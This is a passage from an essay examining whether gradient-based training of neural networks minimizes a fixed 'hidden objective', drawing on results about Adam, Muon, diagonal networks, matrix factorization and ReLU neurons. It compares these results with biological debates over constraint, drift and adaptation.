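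The one-example problem shows roughly how long this takes. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and ε is 10⁻⁸, the default in the software library PyTorch. At first both weights grow by about 0.01 per step. After roughly 600 steps each is about 6.1, the example's score is about 18, and the gradient has fallen to about the size of ε. The steps now point along (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), but they shrink as the score rises. The ratio of the weights has to move from 1 to 1.5 to get halfway to gradient descent's ratio of 2. That requires the score to rise by about another 31, which takes around 400 trillion steps.

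Fan and Szepesvári proved that this gap is general when the steps shrink at a moderate rate. The number of steps before the updates change character grows only as a power of log(1/ε), while the number needed to reach a given ordinary margin grows as a power of 1/ε. They also point out that the boundary's slow turn, which happens after the model classifies every training example correctly, can improve or worsen predictions on new data.

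The margin that training maximizes also depends on how the designer feeds in the examples. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, taking one example per step, converges to the ordinary max-margin direction. In general, the norm that per-sample Adam favors depends on the data. By contrast, Signum (sign descent with momentum) maximizes the same margin for every batch size.

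Muon treats the weights between two layers as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and the largest of them is its spectral norm. An idealized Muon keeps the gradient matrix's directions but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, which makes each update a step of steepest descent in the spectral norm.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended such results beyond linear models. Their networks are smooth and homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They proved that if the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, and the steps shrink fast enough, the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin in the optimizer's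 own norm. This norm is the ordinary length for gradient descent with momentum, the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam without ε, and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon. A maximum-margin solution meets these conditions, but other solutions can too, so the theorem does not guarantee the widest margin.

Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to sort 2,048 MNIST digits into even and odd with several optimizers, using ten random seeds for each. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest ordinary margin, Adam and Signum the largest margins relative to the size of the biggest weight, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The two researchers note that none of these algorithms directly optimizes a margin.

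In practice, Muon only approximates the idealized update, because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation for large matrices. The usual version divides the gradient by its overall size plus a small ε, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values toward 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that in linear classification this version does not keep the spectral margin. In the long run, with suitably small steps, it converges to the same direction as plain gradient descent. When the gradient is tiny compared with ε, the rescaled singular values are tiny too, and each application of the polynomial multiplies all of them by about 3.44. Five applications multiply them all by about 485, so the update is the gradient times a constant.

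They illustrate this with the input (2, 1) written as a diagonal matrix. Gradient descent gives the two weights a ratio of 2, and the spectral max-margin solution has a ratio of 1. With a positive ε and five applications of the polynomial, the ratios approached 2 during 500,000 updates. Without ε, the polynomial overshoots, so the ratio stays at about 0.62, which maximizes neither margin. Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by applying a simpler polynomial more times per step as training went on, and their formula requires 69 applications at the millionth step. Their theorems cover linear models trained on all the data at once.

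Designers add ε for numerical stability and stop after five applications to save computation, but both choices help determine which margin training maximizes in the limit. In response to such results, Gronich and Vardi argue that ε is typically negligible throughout practical training, so the limit without it may describe real runs better. Even if they are right, the preference for a particular norm still comes from the update rule.

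### Whether a constraint is a rival to adaptation

If the update rule explains which zero-loss solution training reaches, the hidden objective looks more like a constraint on how the network is built than a goal. Maynard Smith and colleagues define a developmental constraint partly as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists disagree about how such constraints relate to adaptation. Gould and Lewontin treated constraint and adaptation as competing explanations, while advocates of optimality models treat constraints as part of the background of every adaptive hypothesis and explain traits by selection within them.

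In the mathematics of the margin, the norm of the weights can be either the objective or the constraint. We can minimize the norm while requiring every example to score at least 1, or maximize the lowest score while requiring the norm to be at most 1. The same weight direction solves both problems, so we can't tell from the theorems which role the norm plays and have to look at the training process. Each step of steepest descent lowers the loss, and the norm is used only to measure how far the step goes. This suggests that the norm is the constraint.

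Whether a constraint also explains the outcome depends partly on what counts as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two accounts. On one, causes must be part of a process or transfer energy, so a constraint is only the background against which selection works. On the other, a cause is anything that would have changed the outcome had it been different, so a constraint can be a cause. Sansom proposed testing this in biology by comparing lineages that have the constraint with lineages that lack it. Biologists can only hope that such lineages are alike in every other way, but a designer can build networks that are. Gronich and Vardi changed the optimizer while keeping the network and the digits the same, and the margins changed, so by this test the optimizer is a cause.

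The optimizer competes with adaptation as an explanation in answering only some of Novick's why-questions. It is a background condition when we ask why the network fits its training data, but a rival explanation when we ask why training reached one perfect fit rather than another.

Amundson distinguished constraints on adaptation from constraints on form. Under a constraint on adaptation, a lineage could reach a better form only by passing through less fit ones. Running on two legs might serve kangaroos better than leaping, for example, but the first changes toward running would leave them worse off. Under a constraint on form, development cannot produce the variant at all. The smallest-norm result in regression depends on a constraint on form, because gradient descent from zero can't leave the span of the data and so can't reach the other zero-loss solutions.

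The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a biological case in which the by-product explanation is well supported. Symons proposed, and Lloyd later defended, the view that the female orgasm exists because selection strongly favored the male orgasm and the tissue responsible appears early in development, before the sexes diverge. The third view explains small weights in the same way, as a by-product of how gradient descent builds up weights while lowering the loss.

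### Strong and weak uses of the model

One could still defend the hidden objective with the distinction that Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* uses to separate optimality models from adaptationism. In the strong use of an optimality model, a biologist claims that it represents every important influence on the outcome, so selection is the only important one. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that it correctly represents selection's role, whatever the other influences were.

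The strong use requires the prediction to match the observed trait exactly. The two-stage problem in regression meets this requirement, because training ends exactly where the model predicts. But Potochnik also requires a model in its strong use to include only universal constraints, the physical and biological limits that apply to every organism. Limits specific to one lineage stand in for influences other than selection, so if the model includes them, the match no longer shows that selection produced the trait. The two-stage model fails this second requirement, because its exact prediction depends on a norm that is specific to gradient descent, and Adam uses a different one.

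The weak use allows some mismatch between prediction and outcome, but it still requires that selection act on the trait. Among the zero-loss solutions, training never favors smaller weights for their effect on the loss, so a model that represents small weights as selected is wrong even in this weaker sense. The loss-only model succeeds in its weak use because it correctly represents why the network fits its data and leaves open which solution the network reaches.

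Potochnik also argues that a model can be useful when it fails. One model predicted how the proportion of males in a parasitic wasp's brood should vary with the size of any earlier brood in the same host. Orzack found that the model fit the wasps poorly. He suggested that females detect an earlier brood by a chemical signal that they read imprecisely. The mismatch pointed to a factor outside the model. Similarly, the loss-only model wrongly predicts a tie, and this error points to a factor other than the loss. The hidden objective is a useful, compact description of that factor even if it isn't an adaptation.

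### What selection and drift maximize together

Population genetics also has a hidden objective. Evolution depends on both selection and drift, which is the effect of chance on which variants spread. Drift is stronger in small populations. Iwasa in 1988, and Sella and Hirsh in 2005, showed that selection and drift together can be described as increasing a single quantity, called "free fitness" by analogy with free energy in physics.

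When mutations are rare and reversible, a population has one dominant genotype at a time and occasionally moves to another. In the long run, as *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* explains, the time it spends at a genotype is proportional to

e^(βf),

where f is a measure of the genotype's fitness (in effect, its logarithm) and β is about twice the effective population size. Free fitness is the average of f plus 1/β times the entropy of the population's distribution over genotypes. The long-run pattern is the one that makes free fitness as large as possible. The correspondence with physics is close. In *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*, population size plays the role of inverse temperature and the logarithm of fitness the role of negative energy.

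Suppose 100 genotypes mutate into one another equally often. One produces trait A, and the other 99 produce trait B, whose f is lower by 0.001. The population has trait A 99.6% of the time if β is 10,000, but only 2.7% of the time if β is 1,000. In the smaller population, drift overwhelms A's slight advantage, and B prevails because more genotypes produce it. B has the higher free fitness there, although it is less fit. If we set B's f to zero, free fitness is 0.0046 for a population whose time is spread evenly over the genotypes for B and 0.001 for one that always has A.

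The small population does have an optimum, and maximizing free fitness predicts its long-run state. But this doesn't make drift adaptive, and B isn't an adaptation, because selection worked against it throughout. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* describes the pull toward traits encoded by many genetic sequences as a bias that can arise alongside selection. *Dynamics of Transcription Factor Binding Site Evolution*, a study of short DNA sequences that help switch genes on and off, separates the two influences by expressing the long-run distribution as the exponential of a sum of two terms, one for selection relative to drift and one for the number of genotypes and how mutation connects them.

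The free energy proposed for SGD has the same two-part form, with the loss in place of fitness, and the modified losses also add a term to the loss. The third view treats these sums as biologists can treat free fitness. The whole sum may predict where training goes, but only the loss term represents selection for doing the task. If biologists had defined "adaptive" to mean whatever raises free fitness, trait B would count as adaptive because many genotypes produce it, and the word would no longer distinguish traits that help an organism from traits that don't.

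### Selection by designers

A defender of adaptationist explanation can answer that the relevant selection happens among training methods, not during training. People may favor gradient descent because the networks it trains work on new data, even though that is not why gradient descent favors small weights. If so, the bias toward small weights is a product of that selection.

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) developed this idea in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*. They treat the papers at each year's machine-learning conferences as a generation of a population. The algorithms vary, later papers inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits spread while others disappear. For example, ReLU units have become more common and the older tanh units rarer. They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm outperforms the others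 over all possible problems. An algorithm that does well must therefore suit the problems people actually have, and they argue that the field has built up biases that suit the world as it is.

In this analogy, training a network is development rather than evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording use "development" for everything that happens between the written description of an algorithm and the finished model. They compare how weights adjust during training to how blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen. An implicit bias is then a developmental bias, as the third view holds. But evolution can shape development, so the bias might still be an adaptation of the training method, even though it didn't arise as an adaptation within any one training run.

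This reply succeeds only if designers kept a training method because it performs well on new data, and it does so partly because of the hidden objective. They need not have known about the objective, since natural selection works without anyone's knowledge. Adam dates from 2015, nine years before the proof about its margin. But a trait can also spread because it comes with something else that selection favors, which Potochnik lists among the ways a trait can evolve without being selected itself. If designers adopted Adam because it lowers the training loss quickly, its bias toward a particular margin spread along with its speed and was not selected for its own effects.

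The results on margins don't settle which of these possibilities is right. Fan and Szepesvári found that Adam's later shift toward the ordinary margin can help or hurt on new data. Gronich and Vardi leave open in which settings a designer could improve performance on new data by choosing an optimizer for its bias. In the linear setting, the usual version of Muon ends at the same margin as gradient descent, so a designer could have reason to prefer it there for its behavior earlier in training, but not for its final margin. Kaznatcheev and Kording describe their account as qualitative and acknowledge that nobody has identified what plays the part of genes in the inheritance of algorithms. To show that a bias is an adaptation, researchers would have to compare methods that differ in bias but are alike in speed, stability and computing requirements, and check whether designers' choices follow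 the bias.

### Designing a bias on purpose

The reply is strongest when designers choose a bias deliberately. In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) asked how to build a model so that training favors a chosen kind of solution without a penalty in the loss. They changed the parametrization, which is how the trained numbers determine the model's output.

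Their starting point is the two-weight product from the label-noise example, a parametrization known to favor products near zero. To favor the values −1 and +1 instead, they computed each weight w from two trained numbers, u and v, by the formula

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

They derived a condition under which noisy training drives u to zero, which leaves w = ½v(3 − v²). The slope of this curve is zero at v = 1, where w = 1, and at v = −1, where w = −1, so gradient descent no longer moves v away from these points. Many values of v also give a weight close to one of the two targets. Between v = 0.9 and v = 1, for example, w changes only from 0.986 to 1.

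Aladrah and colleagues tested this on a problem from physics. Sixty magnets can each point up or down, and each of the 1,770 pairs has an interaction strength of −1 or +1. The task was to recover these strengths from 1,062 measurements of the total energy. Because there were fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many sets of strengths fit the data perfectly. Aladrah and colleagues compared the new parametrization with an ordinary linear model and with a linear model that had an explicit penalty for values other than −1 and +1. Over ten runs, both the new parametrization and the penalized model recovered the strengths almost exactly, with a total error below 10⁻¹¹ over all pairs. The ordinary model's total error was 893, or about 0.5 per pair.

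The comparison has limits. Aladrah and colleagues tuned each model's settings by comparing its results with the true strengths, which would be unknown in a real problem. They added noise to the training targets only for the new parametrization, because its bias depends on continuing noise. All ten runs used the same interactions and measurements. The experiment shows that a designed bias can replace a penalty in one controlled problem.

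In this experiment, the designers built in the preference for −1 and +1 because they knew it suited the problem. It is therefore reasonable to call the preference an adaptation of the model, but the designers selected it before training began. If the true strengths had been spread evenly between −1 and +1, the same parametrization would still have favored the two extremes and led training toward the wrong solutions.

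## First test: does a fixed hidden objective exist beyond linear models?

Aladrah and colleagues chose a preference and designed a parametrization to produce it. For most networks, theorists know the parametrization and have to find out which objective training minimizes, if there is one. The vindicator and the defender of the by-product view both assume that there is. If training a network minimizes no fixed objective, both are wrong about that network, and we have only the training dynamics to explain it.

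A fixed objective may depend on the model and its starting point, but not on the training data. In linear regression, distance from the starting point is one such objective. A large family of other functions can also serve as fixed objectives if the designer changes how the weights are computed.

### Parametrizations that keep an objective

Suppose a linear model computes each weight as w = u² − v², and training adjusts u and v instead of w. Theorists call this a diagonal linear network. It can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but its weights move differently. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, gradient flow changes u at the rate −2ug and v at the rate 2vg, so w changes at the rate −4(u² + v²)g. The product uv stays constant, because v grows by the same factor by which u shrinks. If both start at α, then uv is always α², and u² + v² equals √(w² + 4α⁴).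 The weight therefore changes at the rate

−4√(w² + 4α⁴) · g,

which depends on the weight's current value and the starting scale α, but not on how the weight got there. When α is large, this is close to −8α²g for every weight, and training behaves like ordinary gradient flow. When α is tiny, it is close to −4|w|g, so a weight that gets ahead early moves faster and the others barely move.

This is a case of mirror flow, the version of mirror descent with infinitely small steps. Mirror flow has a potential R, a convex function of the weights, and moves the vector ∇R(w) at the rate −∇L(w). Ordinary gradient flow is the case R = ½|w|². As with mirror descent, training a linear regression model from the lowest point of R ends, if it reaches zero loss, at the zero-loss solution with the lowest R. For the diagonal network started at u = v = α, the potential is

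R(w) = ¼ Σ [wᵢ arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) − √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴)],

where arcsinh is nearly linear for small arguments and grows like a logarithm for large ones. As Vardi and Shamir report, Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that this function changes with the starting scale. When α is large, minimizing R amounts to minimizing the sum of squares, or equivalently the ℓ2 norm. When α approaches zero, it amounts to minimizing the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, which favors solutions with many weights at zero.

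The regression example with inputs (1, 2) and desired output 5 shows the change. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 2), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 2.5). At the minimum of R, each weight equals 2α² sinh(cx), where x is its input and c is the same for both weights. Solving for c gives the endpoints below.

| Starting scale α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
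| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

All four runs train on the same example and start with both weights at zero, so the four models initially compute the same function. They differ only in the starting size of the hidden numbers u and v. The objective is real and we can calculate it in advance, which supports the vindicator's view. But it also depends on that starting size, which has nothing to do with the task, as the by-product view predicts.

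### When the order of events makes no difference

The diagonal network has a potential because the product uv stays constant, so the equation for w doesn't depend on the path. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition, which is that the parametrization is commuting. One can raise a weight for a while by moving the trained numbers in the direction that increases it fastest, and then raise another weight in the same way. The parametrization is commuting if the trained numbers always end up in the same place whichever weight is raised first. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, gradient flow on the trained numbers is then mirror flow on the weights. This is because the position of the trained numbers depends only on the total push each weight has received, not on the order of the pushes. The potential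 depends on the parametrization and the starting point, but not on the loss or the data.

A parametrization commutes whenever each weight has its own trained numbers, as in the diagonal network, but it can fail to commute when weights share trained numbers. Suppose two trained numbers a and b determine a symmetric matrix with entries a², ab and b². Raising a² multiplies a by some factor and leaves b unchanged. Raising ab for a time t replaces (a, b) with (a cosh t + b sinh t, a sinh t + b cosh t). Suppose the first operation doubles a, and the second runs for a time t with cosh t = 1.25 and sinh t = 0.75. If the doubling comes first, (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) and then (2.5, 1.5), so ab ends at 3.75. If it comes second, (1, 0) becomes (1.25, 0.75) and then (2.5, 0.75), so ab ends at 1.875.

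Gradient flow on a commuting parametrization is always a mirror flow. Li and colleagues proved a partial converse: if gradient flow on a smooth parametrization is a mirror flow for every starting point and every loss, including losses that change during training, then the parametrization satisfies a condition slightly weaker than commuting. They conjecture that this weaker condition is also sufficient. They also proved that every mirror flow with a smooth potential comes from gradient flow on some commuting parametrization, so a designer could in principle build in almost any smooth convex preference. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, which guarantees that the parametrization exists but gives no easy way to construct it. In the natural examples they discuss, each weight has its own trained parameters, apart from fixed linear combinations, whereas the layers of an ordinary network share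 parameters widely.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

In classification, a fixed objective survives in a weaker form for homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power of the same factor. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer) and no added constants after the first hidden layer. Vardi describes a result by Lyu and Li, and by Ji and Telgarsky, for gradient flow on the logistic loss. Once the loss is small enough, it goes on to zero, the direction of the weights converges, and the limiting direction points to a stationary point of the problem

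minimize |θ|² subject to a score of at least 1 on every example,

where θ contains all the network's weights. At a stationary point, no small change improves the solution to first order. As in Gronich and Vardi's theorem, this does not guarantee the widest margin, and the point need not be even a local optimum.

Consider a network with output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ and a single example with label-signed input (1, 2). Setting u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0 gives a score of 1 and a sum of squares of 2. This point is stationary, because changing u₂ or v₂ alone has no effect on the score while the other is zero. But if both rise to 0.1, they add 0.02 to the score, so u₁v₁ can fall to 0.98 while keeping the score at 1, and the sum of squares drops to 1.98. The best solution sets u₁ and v₁ to zero and u₂v₂ to 0.5, with a sum of squares of 1. Gradient flow from (1, 1, 0, 0) never reaches it, because u₂ and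 v₂ stay at zero.

Starting exactly at zero is artificial, so suppose u₂ and v₂ start at 0.01. They grow at a faster relative rate than u₁ and v₁, and the limiting direction is the max-margin one. But u₂ catches up with u₁ only when both reach 100, where the score is 30,000 and the exponential loss is e⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰. When the loss is 10⁻¹⁰, u₁v₁ is about 22.9 and u₂v₂ about 0.05. A network stopped there relies almost wholly on the first input, although the max-margin solution ignores it. Vardi likewise notes that if training of a deeper diagonal network stops at a fixed loss, the scale of the starting weights can determine which norm the solution favors, even though it has no effect in the limit.

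The objective also concerns the length of the weights, and which functions it favors depends on the architecture. In a fully connected linear network of any depth, training finds the linear function with the widest ordinary margin, as it does in a plain linear model. In a diagonal network with k layers, training favors functions that use few inputs, more strongly as k increases. Networks with skip connections are not homogeneous, and in 2022 Vardi described their bias as not well understood. In 2025, theorists extended the margin result to some non-homogeneous networks.

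The result on homogeneous networks is valuable to defenders of adaptationist explanation because its margin problem has the same form for every dataset. But training may end at a stationary point of that problem that is not even a local optimum.

### Matrix factorization

Theorists first looked for a fixed objective in multilayer regression by studying matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix when only some entries are known. If the model is a product of two unrestricted matrices, W = W₂W₁, it can fit the known entries in infinitely many ways. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* conjectured that training with small steps from a start near zero reaches the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The paper proved this only for the special case where the measurement matrices commute.

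Li and colleagues showed that the proof cannot rely on mirror flow in general. When a model represents W as a matrix times its own transpose, there are starting points and losses for which gradient flow is not a mirror flow with any potential. This rules out one way of deriving an objective, but some other function might still serve as one. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out every norm at once using a two-by-two matrix whose off-diagonal entries must be 1, whose bottom-right entry must be 0, and whose top-left entry is unknown.

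The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of its top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen show that under gradient flow, the determinant of W never changes sign if the layers start out balanced, a condition that random starts near zero satisfy approximately. Suppose the determinant starts positive. As training fits the known entries, the product of the top-right and bottom-left entries approaches 1, so the product of the other two must stay above a number close to 1. Because the bottom-right entry approaches 0, the top-left entry must grow without limit. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, for example, the top-left entry must be about 100 or more. Every norm of the matrix grows with the top-left entry, although setting that entry to 0 would fit the data perfectly.

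This does not depend on a carefully chosen start or on the known entry being exactly 0. If the starting entries come from common random distributions centered on zero, the determinant is positive half the time, however small the entries are. If the bottom-right entry must be 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, training that reaches zero loss ends with a top-left entry of at least 100. The matrix is then finite, but its nuclear norm is about 50 times the smallest possible. Razin and Cohen's proof that training reaches zero loss covers only two layers and a start proportional to the identity matrix. In their experiments with two or more layers, the top-left entry grew as the loss fell.

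Razin and Cohen suggest that training minimizes rank instead. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. The table gives the singular values and effective rank of the matrices that fit the data, for four values of the top-left entry. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the others.

| Top-left entry | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
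|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Training moves down the table, toward higher norm and lower effective rank. In this problem, then, training moves in the direction predicted by minimizing rank, not by minimizing any norm.

Rank still cannot serve as R in the two-stage problem, which asks for the zero-loss solution with the lowest R. Every exact solution here has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2, so ordinary rank cannot distinguish between them. Effective rank can, but it has no minimum, because increasing the top-left entry always lowers it further. It therefore indicates the direction of training but does not select a solution.

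Theorists have partly replaced the hidden objective with a procedure. Vardi reports that others formally refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture and gave evidence that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization is equivalent to Greedy Low-Rank Learning, a heuristic search for a low-rank fit. The heuristic may miss the lowest-rank fit, which is computationally hard to find in the worst case. Someone who thinks hidden objectives only redescribe the dynamics can point out that the best account here describes steps rather than a quantity that the endpoint minimizes. Razin and Cohen also found a tendency toward low rank in experiments on tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions and correspond to a kind of nonlinear network. But Vardi cites a result that gradient flow does not favor low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on small datasets.

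### A single ReLU neuron

The clearest failure of a fixed objective involves a single ReLU unit applied to w·x, a model almost as simple as linear regression. If the output always rose with w·x, training would end at the zero-loss solution nearest the start, but Vardi and Shamir showed that this fails because the ReLU has a flat part, where the output is 0. Their dataset has inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with desired outputs 16, 18 and 0, and they vary γ. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s up to 1, because the third example then gives γ(s − 1), which is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0. The smallest of these solutions is (5, −1, 0), but gradient flow from zero ends elsewhere whenever γ is not 0.

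| γ | Third weight at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.1 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.2 |

The order of events explains this. At the start, the errors on the first two examples are 16 and 18, so they push the weights in the direction 16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0). The second weight therefore rises at first, although it has to end at −1. While it is positive, the third example's output is too high, and the gradient from that example lowers the second and third weights equally. Later the second weight falls until the sum of the second and third weights is below zero, and the third example's output becomes 0, which is its target. From then on, that example contributes nothing to the gradient. The third input is 0 in the first two examples, so the third weight stops changing. With a larger γ, the third example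 pushes the weights harder before this happens.

Every value in the table belongs to a solution of the form (5, −1, s) with s at most 0, and all such solutions fit the data for every γ. Suppose a fixed objective R existed. When γ is 0, training ends at (5, −1, 0), so R must be no higher there than at any other solution of this form. When γ is 5, training ends about 0.2 away from that point, so the same is true there. R therefore has the same value at both points.

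Vardi and Shamir use this single tie to prove that R is constant everywhere except possibly at zero. Rotating all the inputs rotates the training path with them, and multiplying the target outputs by a positive number scales the path by that number, so the tie holds at every nonzero point w. Moving from w by about 4% of its length in any direction perpendicular to it leaves R unchanged, and moving any farther in that direction never makes R lower.

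The proof then has two steps. The first shows that R depends only on a vector's length. Two nearby points of equal length can reach a common third point by such perpendicular moves, so R is equal at both, and a chain of nearby points extends this to any two points of equal length. The second step shows that R is the same at every length. Each perpendicular move leaves R unchanged and makes the vector slightly longer, by a little under 0.1%, so repeated moves reach vectors as long as we like with the same R. Since longer vectors never have a lower R, R must also have that value at every length in between.

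A constant function meets Zhang and colleagues' weak standard but favors no solution. For this neuron, then, no fixed function explains why training reached one perfect fit rather than another. The vindicator cannot reply that we have not yet found the right measure of simplicity, because the theorem covers every function of the weights, including discontinuous ones.

Vardi and Shamir extended the argument to a network that multiplies the neuron's output by a second trained number v. As with a² − b² in the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps |w|² − v² constant, so a start near zero leads to weights with |w| and v nearly equal. An objective can express this balance, but they argue that it must have the same value for all balanced weights. This part of the argument is less secure because it assumes a property of the endpoints that they observed in simulations but did not prove. If the property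 holds, any fixed objective for two-layer ReLU networks in general would also have to be constant among balanced weights in this special case, so it could not be the size of the weights or the number of weights in use.

### Why the data break the tie

Zhang and colleagues found two general mechanisms behind such failures. In one, two-point overlap, two datasets share two perfect fits, and training from the same starting weights reaches a different fit on each dataset. Their example is a network with output a/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ), where training adjusts w and a. Each dataset contains a single example, one with input 1 and desired output 1, and the other with input 12.307 and desired output 1.4. The weights (w, a) that fit each example form a curve, and the two curves cross near (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40), so both crossing points fit both datasets.

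Zhang and colleagues start training at (0.922, 2.868). Training ends near (0.08, 1.92) on the first dataset and near (0.92, 1.40) on the second. The first result requires a fixed objective to be no higher at (0.08, 1.92) than at (0.92, 1.40), and the second requires the reverse. The two values must therefore be equal, so the objective cannot distinguish the endpoints. The same holds if the objective depends on the starting point, as distance does. Distance from the start fails because training on the second dataset ends at the farther point, which is 1.47 away, while the other is 1.27 away.

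Linear regression cannot produce this pattern. If two solutions fit both datasets, training never ends at the one farther from its starting point. The sigmoid network can do so because the slope of its output changes with the weights, so training follows a different curved path on each dataset.

In the one-point overlap, training on several datasets leads to the same endpoint from different directions. The network's output is a·log(1 + eʷˣ), and training starts at w = 0.3 and a = 1. Zhang and colleagues set each desired output to the negative of the network's starting output. Training then lowers a from 1 to −1 while w first falls and then returns to 0.3, whatever the input. The parameters that fit each dataset perfectly form a curve, and for inputs of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 these curves pass through the endpoint (0.3, −1) at different angles. If a smooth objective is lowest at this point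 along every curve, its slope there must be zero in each of these directions, and hence in every direction. Distance from the start doesn't meet this condition, because it increases steadily as a falls.

This mechanism restricts an objective but doesn't always rule it out, because a smooth function can have zero slope at one point and still vary elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give recipes that extend each mechanism to many points and rule out more candidates. One recipe designs the activation function along with the datasets, so it doesn't show that common activation functions produce ties everywhere. The proofs mostly concern networks with one hidden neuron and one training example at a time. Zhang and colleagues expect such overlaps to be common in larger networks, but they haven't proved it. Their expectation is reasonable, since larger networks have more solutions that can overlap.

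### Approximate objectives

A defender of hidden objectives can reply that, under the ReLU theorem, even a very small error counts as a failure. With γ = 5, training ends at weights of length about 5.104, while the smallest zero-loss solution has length 5.099. Minimizing the ℓ2 norm predicts the first two weights exactly and the third to within 0.22. An optimality model in biology that did this well would count as a success. Parker's dung-fly model was off by five minutes for an observed duration of 36 minutes.

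Vardi and Shamir proved that if the neuron's output never falls as w·x rises, gradient flow from zero ends at weights at most twice as long as the shortest weights that fit the data. Under that condition, gradient flow never moves the weights farther from any zero-loss solution. On each example, the output is too high only if w·x is larger than it is at that solution, so correcting the error doesn't increase the distance. Let w\* be the zero-loss solution nearest the start. The final weights are no farther from w\* than the start was, so their distance from the start is at most twice the distance from the start to w\*. When training starts at zero, these distances are the lengths of the final weights and of the shortest weights that fit the data.

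This guarantee is enough for some purposes, such as bounding the error on new data, because doubling the length of the weights weakens such a bound without making it useless. But it only loosely constrains which solution training reaches. In the three-example dataset, it allows any length up to 10.2, so the third weight could be anywhere from −8.8 to 1. It therefore supports the claim that training avoids very large weights, but doesn't explain why training reached −0.2 rather than 0. Training would also minimize many other functions to within some factor, so an approximate objective needs evidence that it is accurate on the problems of interest, as well as a worst-case bound.

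### Objectives that depend on the data

The other reply is to let the objective depend on the data, but only in some simple way, as Vardi and Shamir suggest, which rules out the zero-one function. A related approach keeps the objective fixed but restricts the datasets. Vardi describes a result for two-layer ReLU networks trained on inputs that are all perpendicular to one another. Under certain assumptions about the initial weights, gradient flow reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights.

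The problem in the three-example dataset arose because some of its inputs were not perpendicular. The inputs (4, 2, 0) and (0, 5, 5) have a dot product of 10, so fitting the second example raised the neuron's output on the third. If all the inputs were perpendicular, correcting one example would leave the neuron's output on the others unchanged, so it could not switch the neuron off on any of them.

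Real data are rarely perpendicular, but random inputs with very many dimensions nearly are. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied such inputs in models with one or two ReLU neurons, trained by gradient descent with small finite steps. They found that, with high probability, the set of examples that activate each neuron settles quickly. They also showed that the smallest-norm solution is the shortest weight vector that fits a certain subset of the examples exactly, as a linear model would. The rule is still to minimize length, and only the choice of subset can depend on the data, which is the kind of simple dependence that Vardi and Shamir proposed.

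Lai and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the distance between the endpoint of training and the smallest-norm solution. Both are proportional to √(n/‖λ‖₁), where n is the number of training examples and ‖λ‖₁ is the total variance of the inputs. If each of d input dimensions has variance 1, this is √(n/d). With 100 examples and a million dimensions, the distance is about 0.01 times a constant. They conclude that in high dimensions the two solutions are very close but not identical, so even there training does not exactly minimize the norm.

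Whether the two solutions count as close depends on what their distance is compared with, because the weights are small too. An input with d dimensions of variance 1 has a length of about √d. To give outputs of size 1 on n nearly perpendicular inputs, the weights must have a length of about √(n/d), which shrinks at the same rate as the distance between the solutions. On a new random input, the solutions' outputs differ by an amount of this order, which is tiny compared with the training outputs. But the bounds alone do not show that the distance between the solutions becomes small relative to the weights.

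The theorem also requires far more dimensions than examples. If the variances are equal and the training outputs are similar in size, the number of dimensions must exceed a large constant times the square of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require well over a million dimensions. MNIST, by contrast, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

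## Second test: does the hidden objective do any work?

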